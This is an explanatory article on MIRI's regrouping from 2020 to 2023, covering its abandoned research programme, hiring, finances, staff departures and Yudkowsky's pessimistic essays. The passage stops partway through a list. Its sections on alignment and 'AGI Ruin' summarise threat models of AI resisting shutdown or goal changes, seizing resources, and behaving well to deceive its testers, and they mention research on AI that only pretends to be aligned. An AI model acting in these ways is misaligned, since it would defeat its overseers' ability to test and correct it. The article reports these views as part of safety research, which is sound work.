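# MIRI's regrouping in 2022–2023: hiring, staff leave and the change of strategy

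## What was MIRI trying to do, and why was it regrouping by the end of 2020?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from AI smarter than humans. In December 2020 it announced that its main research programme had largely failed and that it was "regrouping", its word for looking for a new plan. Over the next three years it hired few people, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky took a sabbatical, and its leaders publicly expressed their pessimism about AI. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in a January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024). MIRI had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, according to its December 2024 status report (MIRI, 2024), though popular accounts often date the slowdown from 2022.

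### Alignment, and why MIRI fears extinction

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI thinks failing to solve it could kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem*, a briefing written after the change of strategy, gives the most complete short version of the argument.

The argument starts from the expectation that AI will surpass human ability. In the board game Go, programs went within about a year from never beating a human professional to never losing to one. An AI that can carry out long, complicated tasks in a world full of surprises must keep steering towards an outcome whatever gets in the way, much as the chess program Stockfish does. This doesn't require feelings or humanlike desires. But for almost any goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it controls more resources. People who might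 switch it off, or who need the same resources, are then obstacles to a system that is smarter than they are.

None of this would be fatal if the AI had the right goal, but MIRI expects it to have the wrong one, because developers do not write goals into a modern AI. They train it by rewarding behaviour, which does not determine the goals that produce the behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes and produced people who like sugar and fat, even in junk food that harms them. Engineers normally find such mistakes by trial and error, but a mistake with a superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

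Critics tend to dispute the last step. One commenter on MIRI's fundraiser post (MIRI, 2025) accepted that such an AI would be hard to make safe, but called certain or near-certain extinction a much narrower claim. An AI might strike a deal with humanity, or might have no goals of its own and work as a tool. The commenter argued that ruling those cases out requires knowing in detail how real systems work. A MIRI employee replied that people should not rely too much on what they can imagine, and that current systems were already confirming MIRI's predictions about such things as deception and hacking. Earlier in the exchange, the employee had said that in Yudkowsky's view the design of an AI does not really matter to the outcome, except that some particular design might make reliable alignment possible. MIRI spent the years from 2017 to 2020 looking for such a design.

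### Four strategies in seventeen years

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky then examined this assumption and concluded that he had been completely wrong. Around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment, which it called "the Friendly AI problem".

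From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities of people who might care about such risks. According to MIRI's timeline, Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to the forum LessWrong, and the institute co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its current name and made agent foundations its main work.

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what it is to be a reasoning, goal-directed agent. The usual models put the agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a chessboard. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world, and it would also have to reason about itself. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory that covered this case. One result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The purpose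 was to be less confused about what reasoning is before anyone had to build a very powerful reasoner. Logical induction has no direct engineering use, and MIRI did not intend it to have any.

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, commissioned reviews from eight academics and decided against giving MIRI a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It judged that MIRI had made limited progress on the agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund.

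### The 2017 research programme

By 2017 MIRI's senior staff thought they might have less time before artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a human) than they had expected. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cited the money and talent flowing into AI and the ease with which the program AlphaGo had surpassed the best Go players. The staff had only moved some probability towards earlier dates, and still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. They started a new, exploratory line of research alongside agent foundations and kept it private.

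Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the programme a year later in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). He said its most ambitious theme was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent.

Gradient descent is the method by which developers train nearly all modern AI. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values. The developers choose a measure of error and run the network on examples. For each value, they compute whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then shift the value slightly in the direction that lowers it:

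new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error)

After enough repetitions the network performs well, but nobody has designed the mechanism inside it, and nobody can simply read off what that mechanism is aiming at. Soares feared that researchers could reach AGI this way without understanding what they had made, as evolution had done with human beings.

MIRI therefore wanted a method that was as broadly applicable as gradient descent but whose workings people could see and direct from the start. Soares did not expect it to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or convenience. MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent as thinking, and to test deep alignment problems in working software. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor of the work about three years before. Much of the code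 was in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. One attraction was that good engineers could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

Very little of this reached the public. In 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results stayed inside unless someone decided to release them. The main worry was that publishing insights might help others build dangerous AI sooner, and Soares saw no way to tell in advance which ones would. He illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, and it doesn't speed anything up. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should share them widely. But they might instead be like probability theory, which looked equally harmless for a long time and later became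 part of the basis of machine learning.

There was also a more practical reason: researchers were avoiding ideas when they worried about where those ideas might lead, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed notes. He expected substantial drawbacks: less outside feedback, and more difficulty recruiting researchers and persuading donors. Another became clear in 2020, when the programme failed and almost nobody outside MIRI could examine what had failed.

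### The update of December 2020

A year before the verdict, MIRI was still expanding. In its December 2019 fundraiser, MIRI (2019) reported that its research team would soon have 20 members and that it expected to add about ten more people by the end of 2021. Soares described "a sense of steady progress" and said he felt a little less confused each week. He also said he was disappointed, because he had expected exciting results sooner and had spent the time repairing his own concepts. He still predicted such results "before too long".

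In its December update, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as writing that the project had "at this point, largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the work to keep their main efforts on it, which is a weaker claim than saying the approach cannot work. Soares did not know why it had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the domain might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. The cause matters because bad execution can be fixed, unlike a false theory. Many at MIRI, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory.

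The deciding factor was time, because alignment research is useful only if it is ready before someone builds AGI. Even a sound line of work is not worth continuing if, at its present pace, it would arrive too late. Soares argued that researchers in that position would do better to drop it and move to a project with a real chance of putting the first AGI systems on foundations that allow alignment.

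The argument is valid, but it depends on two estimates, the time remaining and the difficulty of the problem, and Soares did not quantify either. He had also written in 2019 that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, so a slow year was weak evidence by itself. The argument was also for moving to something better, which MIRI did not have. Its research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from anyone, and said that losing faith in their own approach had not made the alternatives look better. MIRI was therefore in a "state of regrouping" and had no new programme.

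The update described three outcomes for the staff who had worked on the programme. Some were leaving MIRI, because the new direction no longer suited their particular skills. Others were trying to rescue the 2017 lines of research, and a third group had moved to different experiments. Bourgon, then chief operating officer and the update's author, also listed three possible futures, which could overlap:

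- MIRI might house a range of different approaches to alignment, with researchers exchanging ideas between them.
- It might explore for a while and then commit to one entirely new approach, if it found one with a real chance.
- It might carry theories and insights from the 2017 programme into later plans in another form.

All three were plans for research. Nothing in the list resembles the turn to policy and public communication that MIRI made in 2023.

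The pandemic partly explains the timing. MIRI had moved much of its work to rural areas in March 2020, and many researchers lived and worked together there in small quarantine groups. They found that they tried things and dropped them faster, and Bourgon called the move away from the 2017 programme the biggest resulting change of course. Agent foundations research continued, and MIRI wrote in its newsletter of "scaling back" the 2017 programme, not of stopping it.

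In the comments on the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, apparently the writer Duncan Sabien, wrote more bluntly that a large and speculative research push had been "absolutely the right bet" and had produced "(essentially) nothing". He dated the push to 2020/2021, so he may have meant the last phase of the 2017 programme or an attempt that followed it.

### Was MIRI short of money?

MIRI was not running out of funds when it dropped its main project and let staff go. In a summary on LessWrong, it wrote, "Our funding situation is good". In December 2020, Bourgon estimated that year's spending at slightly more than $7.4 million, above the $6.8 million he had forecast, largely because of the cost of relocating staff and other pandemic precautions. He budgeted between $6 million and $7.5 million for 2021. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because, Bourgon said, it would make its case to donors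 when its plans were more solid.

The tax filings support this. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the news organisation ProPublica's collection of those filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
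| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |

MIRI ran a deficit in 2019, when it was planning to grow, and a small surplus in 2020, when it gave up on the programme. Its net assets at the end of 2020 would have covered roughly 15 to 19 months of the 2021 budget. A year earlier, it had said it wanted reserves of 15 to 18 months. In April 2020, MIRI (2020) had also announced a two-year grant of $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy, which had once thought little of agent foundations. Together with an earlier grant, it covered about 60% of the predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

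Two cryptocurrency gifts made up 78% of MIRI's $25.6 million revenue in 2021. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous investor gave MKR tokens, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million, and that Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave 1,050 units of its currency, worth $4.4 million. Accounts that attribute the year's revenue to the Ethereum gift are therefore only partly right, since it made up about 17% of the total. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, with the rest available in 2025, so the jump in revenue overstates what MIRI could spend at once.

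MIRI announced both gifts in May 2021, five months after the update, so they had no part in the decision to regroup, but they helped MIRI afford a long search. MIRI did not hold another fundraiser until December 2025. It said it hadn't needed one sooner because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021, and because its research ambitions were smaller while it was rethinking its strategy.

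## How far did MIRI stop hiring, and who took leave or left?

After 2020 MIRI mostly chose not to grow, although it had the money to. Hiring slowed but did not stop. MIRI had 31 employees in 2021 and 32 in 2022, according to Intellispect, a website that reproduces data from nonprofits' tax filings. Yudkowsky seems to be the only employee who has publicly described taking a sabbatical, and he did so in February 2023. Several other people left, some as MIRI wound down the 2017 programme.

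### The hiring slowdown

Much of the public evidence on hiring comes from one applicant, who posted on LessWrong as "seed" and told her story in full in June 2022, in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*. On 26 February 2020 she applied to be a software engineer. The recruiting company Triplebyte, which ran the first test, told her on 9 March that she had done "particularly well". Buck Shlegeris, who handled MIRI's applications, rejected her the same day but sent a list of tasks that could get her application reconsidered. She finished one, eight chapters of exercises for the proof checker Lean, and he told her he was impressed. Two months later he wrote that MIRI was not hiring because of the pandemic, and promised to contact her when it started again. By her account, MIRI paused hiring for at least this job in the spring of 2020, about half a year before it announced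 that it was regrouping.

In February 2021 she heard that Shlegeris had left MIRI, and asked on LessWrong why the job ads were still up, in a thread titled *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021). Anna Salamon, an unpaid member of MIRI's board, replied that she was not an official spokesperson. She attributed the slowdown in hiring partly to the pandemic, which mattered less for niche jobs that people could do remotely or start without MIRI's usual in-person internship. She also said that some research programmes were regrouping to settle their direction before expanding again. But she knew of three hires in the previous few months, each to assist a particular person with a particular thing. Salamon admitted that MIRI should have changed its job ads and had been procrastinating.

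A colleague then changed the careers page to say that MIRI was hiring more slowly, and gave both causes. Shlegeris's comment in the same thread, which credited "Anna and Rob" with the answers, identifies the colleague as Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's research communications. Shlegeris also confirmed that he still processed applications, although Salamon believed that Shlegeris had mostly stopped working at MIRI and was doing this as a contractor.

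The slowdown continued into early 2022, when MIRI's careers page carried two job ads and the sentence "we're doing less hiring than in recent years", which a commenter quoted on the LessWrong post *Have You Tried Hiring People?* In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that its agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 and that the organization had not tried to expand it. MIRI often sent researchers and engineers who did not fit its unusual niches to Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

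MIRI started a new team in September 2022, according to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa 2023). Its first members were Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Kwa. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and Jeremy Gillen joined a little later. Six researchers in about half a year is a lot for an organisation with some thirty employees. MIRI therefore began recruiting researchers again in 2022, the same year from which popular accounts date the slowdown.

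### Did MIRI recruit badly?

The applicant from 2020 never got her call. By June 2022 she had concluded that the pandemic explained at most two months of the delay, since other technology companies had kept hiring and MIRI itself had hired for three other jobs. She suspected that by the end of February 2020 MIRI no longer needed programmers and wanted people with new research ideas, and that Shlegeris had avoided an awkward refusal because of the pandemic. In the spring of 2020 she had predicted that MIRI would not go back to hiring programmers after the pandemic and would never contact her. As far as she could tell, both predictions had come true.

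MIRI had already conceded some of this in February 2021, when Salamon and Bensinger both named the rethinking of strategy as a cause. But her prediction doesn't establish what MIRI intended in early 2020. It would also have come true if MIRI had meant to hire programmers and then, at the end of the year, given up the programme that needed them.

A former MIRI employee who replied to her gave a more mundane explanation. MIRI had tracked applications in Asana, a task-management program, but had no targets for how quickly or how often applicants should get an answer. Refusing people was easy once MIRI had decided to, but the decision was hard because a small team has to consider whether a candidate fits the next area where it wants to grow, or might fit in a year. Borderline applicants therefore waited a long time, and some never heard back. The operations team was good but mostly did not run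 recruitment, and nobody treated the public web pages as a priority. This account fits what happened to her without anyone having lied, although the former employee knew less about the engineering jobs than about the others.

She lived in Russia and wanted to leave, and she spent the weeks before the deadline for American work visas on MIRI's exercises instead of applying to other companies. She learned only later that MIRI could apply for such visas all year round, or at least had been able to some years before.

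Other critics complained more broadly that MIRI was rich and said it needed research, but did not seem to be trying to pay for any. *Have You Tried Hiring People?* collects an argument about this from the comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten. MIRI's "recommended path" to a research fellowship required applicants to attend at least one MIRI workshop before applying. They were also supposed to go to several meetings of a local discussion group and post original ideas on MIRI's forum. A commenter called Froolow looked for the workshops and found that the last one listed was from 2018. The discussion group nearest to the mathematician Terence Tao's office in Los Angeles was six hours away by car. Froolow thought the page looked like a scam, and suggested that MIRI pay headhunters perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 per hire to find talented people, whom it could then pay well.

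Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher from outside MIRI, replied that MIRI did have "a massive pile of funding" and was desperate for more useful research, but that it was hard to buy this kind of work with money. An employer can pay strangers to improve a number that is easy to measure. To judge a piece of alignment research, researchers who are already scarce have to spend time reading it, checking it and considering the argument for why it matters. Kokotajlo also guessed that the best people are a hundred times as productive as those at the 95th percentile, so hiring more widely would add little. He had no data for this, and said he didn't really understand why money helped so little.

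Another commenter, Daniel Kirmani, proposed a way around the problem of judging. MIRI could ask many people for research, have experts check a small random sample, and reward authors according to the quality of the work checked. If the experts read one paper in ten and MIRI paid ten times the normal reward for each good one they read, authors could expect the same income as if the experts had read everything. But the experts would also miss about nine in ten of the good papers. If Kokotajlo is right that nearly all the value lies in a handful of them, the experts would probably miss most of the papers MIRI wants to find.

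MIRI had no new programme, so more engineers would have had little to build, though the critics also assumed that work was waiting for them. Yudkowsky made a similar point about money in February 2023 on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless (a *Full Transcript* later appeared on LessWrong). He said he was not sure what he would do if someone gave MIRI another $50 million. MIRI would hold on to it, he said, as it was doing with its last large cryptocurrency gift, until it found a use that would help.

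By then MIRI lacked people who could supply a direction themselves. The applicant reported in June 2022 that it wanted executives who could run large alignment programmes mostly on their own. She had learned this from comments on LessWrong, because the careers page did not mention it. The omission is hard to defend whatever one thinks research needs, and Bensinger himself had been asking in public how MIRI could improve its hiring. In early 2024 another LessWrong user checked the careers page and found it largely unchanged.

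### Payroll and spending in 2022

The claim that MIRI had shrunk to a handful of people comes from a forum post by Roko (2024), a user of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, who wrote that MIRI had 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022. According to Intellispect, MIRI's tax filing for that year reports 32 employees. The number 11 may come from the filing's pay table, which has 11 names in ProPublica's copy, including three unpaid directors. The table covers only officers, directors and the best-paid employees.

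The filing's employee count normally includes everyone who earned wages at any time that year, so fewer than 32 may have been working there in December. But 11 is too low for the wages MIRI paid. Staff other than officers earned $3.0 million in 2022, of which the five employees in the table earned $1.04 million. The remaining $1.96 million or so went to people who each earned less than $149,922, the lowest pay among the five, so there must have been more than a dozen of them.

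Spending did fall. MIRI (2024) gave the range for 2019 to 2023 as $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year, with the low in 2022. The filings show a fall of about $1.48 million from 2021, but it was not the result of a shrinking staff. These are the items that account for most of it, from the same filings:

| | 2021 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $6,805,494 | $5,329,275 | −$1,476,219 |
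| Premises | $1,074,570 | $269,072 | −$805,498 |
| Wages, excluding officers | $3,528,898 | $3,003,402 | −$525,496 |

More than half of the saving came from premises, presumably because MIRI no longer needed as much of the rural housing it had taken on during the pandemic. Wages fell by less than the $599,902 that Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, earned at MIRI in 2021. He does not appear in the table for 2022, and if MIRI paid him nothing that year, its wage bill for everyone else rose slightly. In 2023 total spending went back up to $6.88 million, according to ProPublica.

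### Yudkowsky's sabbatical

A Bankless host asked Yudkowsky what he was doing at MIRI to resist the end he predicted. He answered that he was "on something of a sabbatical right now" and so had time for podcasts. He said that he had been working on the problem for 20 years, that it had become clear to him that everyone was going to die, and that he felt "kind of burned out" and was resting.

He had no firm plan for afterwards. He thought he might go to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, or to Conjecture, a smaller AI safety company, or to Redwood Research, the only one of the three he said he really trusted. He would see whether he could do anything clever there with "giant inscrutable matrices", his phrase for neural networks. Or he might just keep writing about why alignment is hard. He said he was older and in poor health, and might not work as hard as he used to.

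Yudkowsky did not say when the sabbatical began or how long it would last, and the filings don't help to date it. MIRI reported a 60-hour week for him in 2022, but it entered the same figure for Soares and Bourgon, so this is probably a convention rather than a record of hours. His pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023. The filings don't explain the increase, but he was clearly not on unpaid leave for most of 2023.

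He did not move to any of the three organisations. By October 2023 MIRI had made him chairman of its board, which MIRI (2023) described as recognising the influence his views already had there.

The public record does not show whether any other employees took leave. Kwa cut his hours at MIRI from full time to quarter time after March 2023, but he does not call this leave. The evidence supports only one man's sabbatical, under way in February 2023, so accounts in which MIRI's staff went on sabbatical together in 2022 go beyond the evidence.

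### Departures and morale

More people are known to have left. In its December 2020 update, MIRI said that some staff on the 2017 programme were leaving, and Shlegeris had mostly left by February 2021. In its filing for 2021, MIRI wrote that it was "winding down" the research begun in 2017, and by the end of that year most of its engineers had left. The pay tables partly reflect these departures. Two of the five best-paid employees of 2020, who had earned $179,933 and $171,089, are missing from the 2021 table, even though the lowest-paid non-officer listed there earned $143,881. Kmett left a year later.

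These departures hardly changed the reported number of employees, which suggests that MIRI replaced many of the people it lost, though often with people in different jobs. The word "slowdown" is therefore a little misleading, because MIRI stopped growing but apparently still hired people.

Evan Hubinger's departure differed from the others because he was an alignment researcher whose work did not depend on the 2017 programme's engineering. He had been among MIRI's best-paid employees in each year from 2020 to 2022, and moved to Anthropic in January 2023. He shared the critics' view that MIRI's hiring bar was too high.

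In the October 2023 announcement that Bourgon had taken over from him as head of MIRI, Soares wrote that "morale has been low" in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. He added that this had changed somewhat over the past year or so, as wider awareness of AI opened up new political possibilities. The announcement also introduced two senior hires.

Asked about the remark, Bourgon said that most people at MIRI were pessimistic about humanity's chances and had become more so. Soares and Yudkowsky were both open about their despair, and Bourgon thought that hearing it from both the chief executive and the founder had been rough on the organisation. He hoped to do better at rallying people. Neither man said that low morale had made anyone leave, and their comments do not show that it did.

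MIRI also stopped sending its newsletter. Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined the communications team, revived it in April 2024 "after a hiatus since July 2022". MIRI had assembled Hebbar's team and changed its strategy during the hiatus. Stewart wrote that the team was growing again, and that MIRI was hiring for communications and for research on the technical side of AI regulation.

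## What did MIRI do in 2021 and 2022, and had it given up?

MIRI continued its alignment research in 2021 and 2022, but on a smaller scale. It put much of its effort into arguing publicly that nobody, including MIRI, was on track to solve alignment, and many readers concluded that it had given up. This was true only in the narrow sense that Soares and Yudkowsky, who largely set MIRI's direction, no longer saw a technical research programme that deserved their own main effort.

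In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI listed four activities for the two years:

- looking for more promising plans
- supporting agent foundations and the remains of the 2017 research programme on a smaller scale, while exploring a few other ideas
- discussing the danger with people outside MIRI who worked on it
- writing up its background views

MIRI also helped set up a co-working space for other AI safety organisations, such as Redwood Research. It searched for a plan but adopted none before 2023, so most outsiders knew it in these years through its discussions and essays.

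### The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

Between November 2021 and February 2022, MIRI published the discussions as a series of lightly edited chat logs, the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). Besides Yudkowsky and Soares, the main participants were Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI; Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center; and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. All five worked on the danger from AI, but the two from MIRI were much more pessimistic than the other three.

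In the opening instalment, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky how he would redirect alignment researchers if he could. His first answer was "I don't know." He thought almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems and choosing projects that were sure to end in a publishable paper. He thought Christiano's ideas were all wrong, but said that with ten more people like Christiano "something might go right". He also wanted a group of trusted people who could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them, though he did not know how to create one. Such a group would be ready for a "miracle", his term for a pleasant surprise that showed he was wrong about some part of the problem.

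By the end of the series, the participants were arguing about how to think about the future. A reader, Vaniver, remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one coherent picture of what would happen, his "mainline", whereas others made claims that were merely not absurd. Shah replied that he had a probability distribution over many futures. When he said something might happen, he meant that futures containing it had a substantial share of the probability. He thought reasoning from a single future was an obviously bad way to handle something so uncertain.

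Soares worried that people who think about many futures at once take shortcuts, describing the futures by their properties and losing track of which properties exclude each other. They are like someone who claims to imagine a number that is both even and odd. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't support that claim, which requires a single number with both properties. Soares therefore wanted optimists to describe in detail one future in which AI goes well, and said that almost nobody visibly tried.

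Shah agreed that working through an example is a useful check. But an example can only show that a future is possible, and Christiano suggested why the two sides would still disagree about how likely it was. Yudkowsky tended to reject a hopeful future because it broke some regularity that he expected to hold in all futures. Someone who did not believe in the regularity would find the same future improbable only because it was described in detail, which makes any future improbable. If Christiano was right, more examples would not have settled much, because the disagreement was about the regularities.

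### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and knew it, and that humanity was not going to solve it either. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He had already said in the November discussion that preparing for a miracle probably looked like trying to die with more dignity.

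He gave dignity an exact measure, humanity's log-odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds:

dignity gained = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds)

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98. Raising it from 50% to 67% also roughly doubles them, from 1:1 to about 2:1. Each step adds about one bit to the log odds, but the first saves humanity in one more case out of a hundred and the second in seventeen more.

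Yudkowsky chose the measure partly for motivation. He thought the chance was so small that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%", but on his scale doubling it still counts as a full bit. For someone who knows the current odds, the measure does not change which project is best, because whatever raises the odds most also raises the probability most. But it hides how little a bit adds to the probability when the odds are very low. Yudkowsky took this into account in deciding how hard to work. He had worked hardest when he put the chance of survival around 50%, where extra effort makes the most difference, and had partly burned himself out. Now, he wrote, he was "taking some time partways off". This was ten months before he described himself as on sabbatical, so he had begun to cut back by the spring of 2022.

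In much of the essay, Yudkowsky warns against what desperate people might do. Someone with a doubtful plan may reason that everyone dies if it fails, so they may as well assume it will work. Yudkowsky objected that people never stop at one such assumption. If three independent assumptions each have a one-in-ten chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand, and a person who plans on that basis is no longer planning for the real world. He also rejected lying to keep people calm and breaking ordinary ethical rules for schemes that would fail anyway. He thought that if some unexpected hope did appear, only people who had kept facing reality could make use of it. He told readers to keep working, since even a slightly longer fight adds dignity.

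Many readers felt he was telling them the opposite. A commenter called AI_WAIFU wrote that, emotionally, adopting this goal was "tantamount to giving up". Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, was willing to assume that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but he found the framing depressing and doubted it would help him do so. His title borrows the card-game advice that a losing player should play for the cards that could still win. Another reader said the essay had helped persuade them to start working on alignment.

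The essay's date and title added to the confusion, and some readers could not tell whether despair was now MIRI's policy. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then calls the essay a preview of what he may need to say later, and finally tells the reader to decide by working out what is true.

A MIRI employee, evidently Rob Bensinger, posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He wrote that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes. Many of MIRI's research leaders did think humanity's chances were very low and would make decisions accordingly, he wrote, but MIRI had not given up, and its researchers did not have to share this view. He had surveyed them a year earlier, and the five who replied put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five therefore gave humanity roughly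 a one-in-three chance, although five answers may not represent the whole staff.

He also agreed that MIRI was overdue for a post about its strategy, and hoped to publish one in the "not-distant future". The post appeared in January 2024, 21 months after the essay. MIRI can fairly complain that people misread Yudkowsky, but for a long time it gave them little else to read about its plans.

### "AGI Ruin"

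In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He set a low bar for success, saying he would accept an AGI that carried out some enormous and useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He didn't think alignment was impossible, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared the missing knowledge to a discovery about neural networks, most of which relied for decades on a fragile function, the sigmoid, until researchers found that a much simpler one, max(*x*, 0), worked better. Alignment may have similarly simple solutions, but researchers have to find them in time.

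They also have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Waiting doesn't remove the problem, because computing power and knowledge keep spreading. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too.

Yudkowsky argued that a careful developer cannot prevent disaster by building only weak, harmless systems, because somebody else will build a powerful one. He thought the developer must use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a powerful system. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He used it to show roughly how much power such an act requires, and did not propose doing it. An AI with that much power could also kill everyone, so he concluded that no AI weak enough to be safe could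 perform a pivotal act.

The developer then has to train such an AI in conditions where its mistakes are harmless and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to conditions where mistakes do harm. But some faults may appear only once a system is very capable. For example, an AI might behave well to deceive its testers, and testing a system too weak to think of this would not reveal the problem.

Much depends on how suddenly the dangerous abilities arrive. If they come gradually, developers get more than one try and may see serious failures while they can still correct them. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Thomas and Eli (2022) disagreed about the general outlook. Thomas thought it about 70% likely that abilities would jump too fast for testing to give useful warning. Eli valued MIRI's essays but was much more optimistic about avoiding the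 difficulties they describe, and put the chance of doom at about 45%.

The slow progress so far is also weaker evidence than it looks. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein replaced the ideas that had made them look for it. That is a good reason to fund people who start from different assumptions. But it doesn't show that a comparable insight would come before AGI, and Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the insight come too late.

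Some of MIRI's researchers were more hopeful. While working there, Evan Hubinger published a positive case for how people might align AI built with ordinary methods, and MIRI linked to it in its newsletter.

### The research that continued

The MIRI section of Thomas and Eli's August 2022 overview describes a working research organisation. They counted 11 research staff there, compared with 12 to 15 at Redwood Research and about 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI. They understood MIRI to be supporting independent researchers who each followed their own direction, in the hope that one of them would find something. This fits Bensinger's statement that researchers did not need Yudkowsky's or Soares's approval for what they worked on.

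Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski continued working on agent foundations. Hubinger studied how to prevent training from producing an AI that only pretends to be aligned. Vanessa Kosoy was developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning with deliberately imprecise probabilities. The theory lets an agent that is part of the world reason well with only a vague model of that world. Her work had grown out of the 2017 programme, and MIRI funded it for several years.

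MIRI also tried a project much closer to current AI, the Visible Thoughts Project. It offered $1.2 million in bounties for long interactive stories in which the writers included the thinking behind each step. The aim was to train a language model on these stories to write out its reasoning, so that people could follow it.

Thomas admired much of the theory but doubted that it would connect with real AI systems in time, and he put the chance below 10% for work like Kosoy's. He wanted MIRI to mentor more people, approach more of them individually, expand, and try a wider range of things. He also wanted it to explain itself with fewer metaphors, for example by saying why alignment needs mathematics instead of presenting a dialogue about rockets. He was evidently the Thomas Larsen who joined MIRI's new team about five months later, so he did not think MIRI was hopeless.

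### In what sense had MIRI given up?

In a 2023 LessWrong thread, Raymond Arnold, who helps run the site and posts as Raemon, defended MIRI against the charge that it had shown little visible activity. He called "AGI Ruin" one of the most important pieces of the past several years and said that the Conversations counted as output too. But he added that MIRI had "at least temporarily" given up on carrying out technical research agendas itself.

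Duncan Sabien, who worked at MIRI, replied that agent foundations research had never stopped, although it had "stuttered a bit" when the team went remote and its members changed. He said that another team, which he supported operationally, had worked continuously since 2017. He thought Arnold had instead noticed a change in Soares and Yudkowsky. In 2020, both would have said that they regularly spent part of the working day on a technical research agenda, but in 2023 neither would.

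Someone else at MIRI, apparently Bensinger again, agreed with Sabien. He wrote that Arnold's statement was false of MIRI, but that Soares and Yudkowsky did not currently see an agenda promising enough to focus on themselves or to make MIRI's overriding priority. If somebody brought them a good idea, he said, they would "jump on it". He was puzzled that critics said MIRI had "given up" when they could more fairly have said that it was adrift or did not know what to do.

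MIRI's defenders listed the work of the past couple of years:

- Three full-time staff were working on a surviving branch of the 2017 programme.
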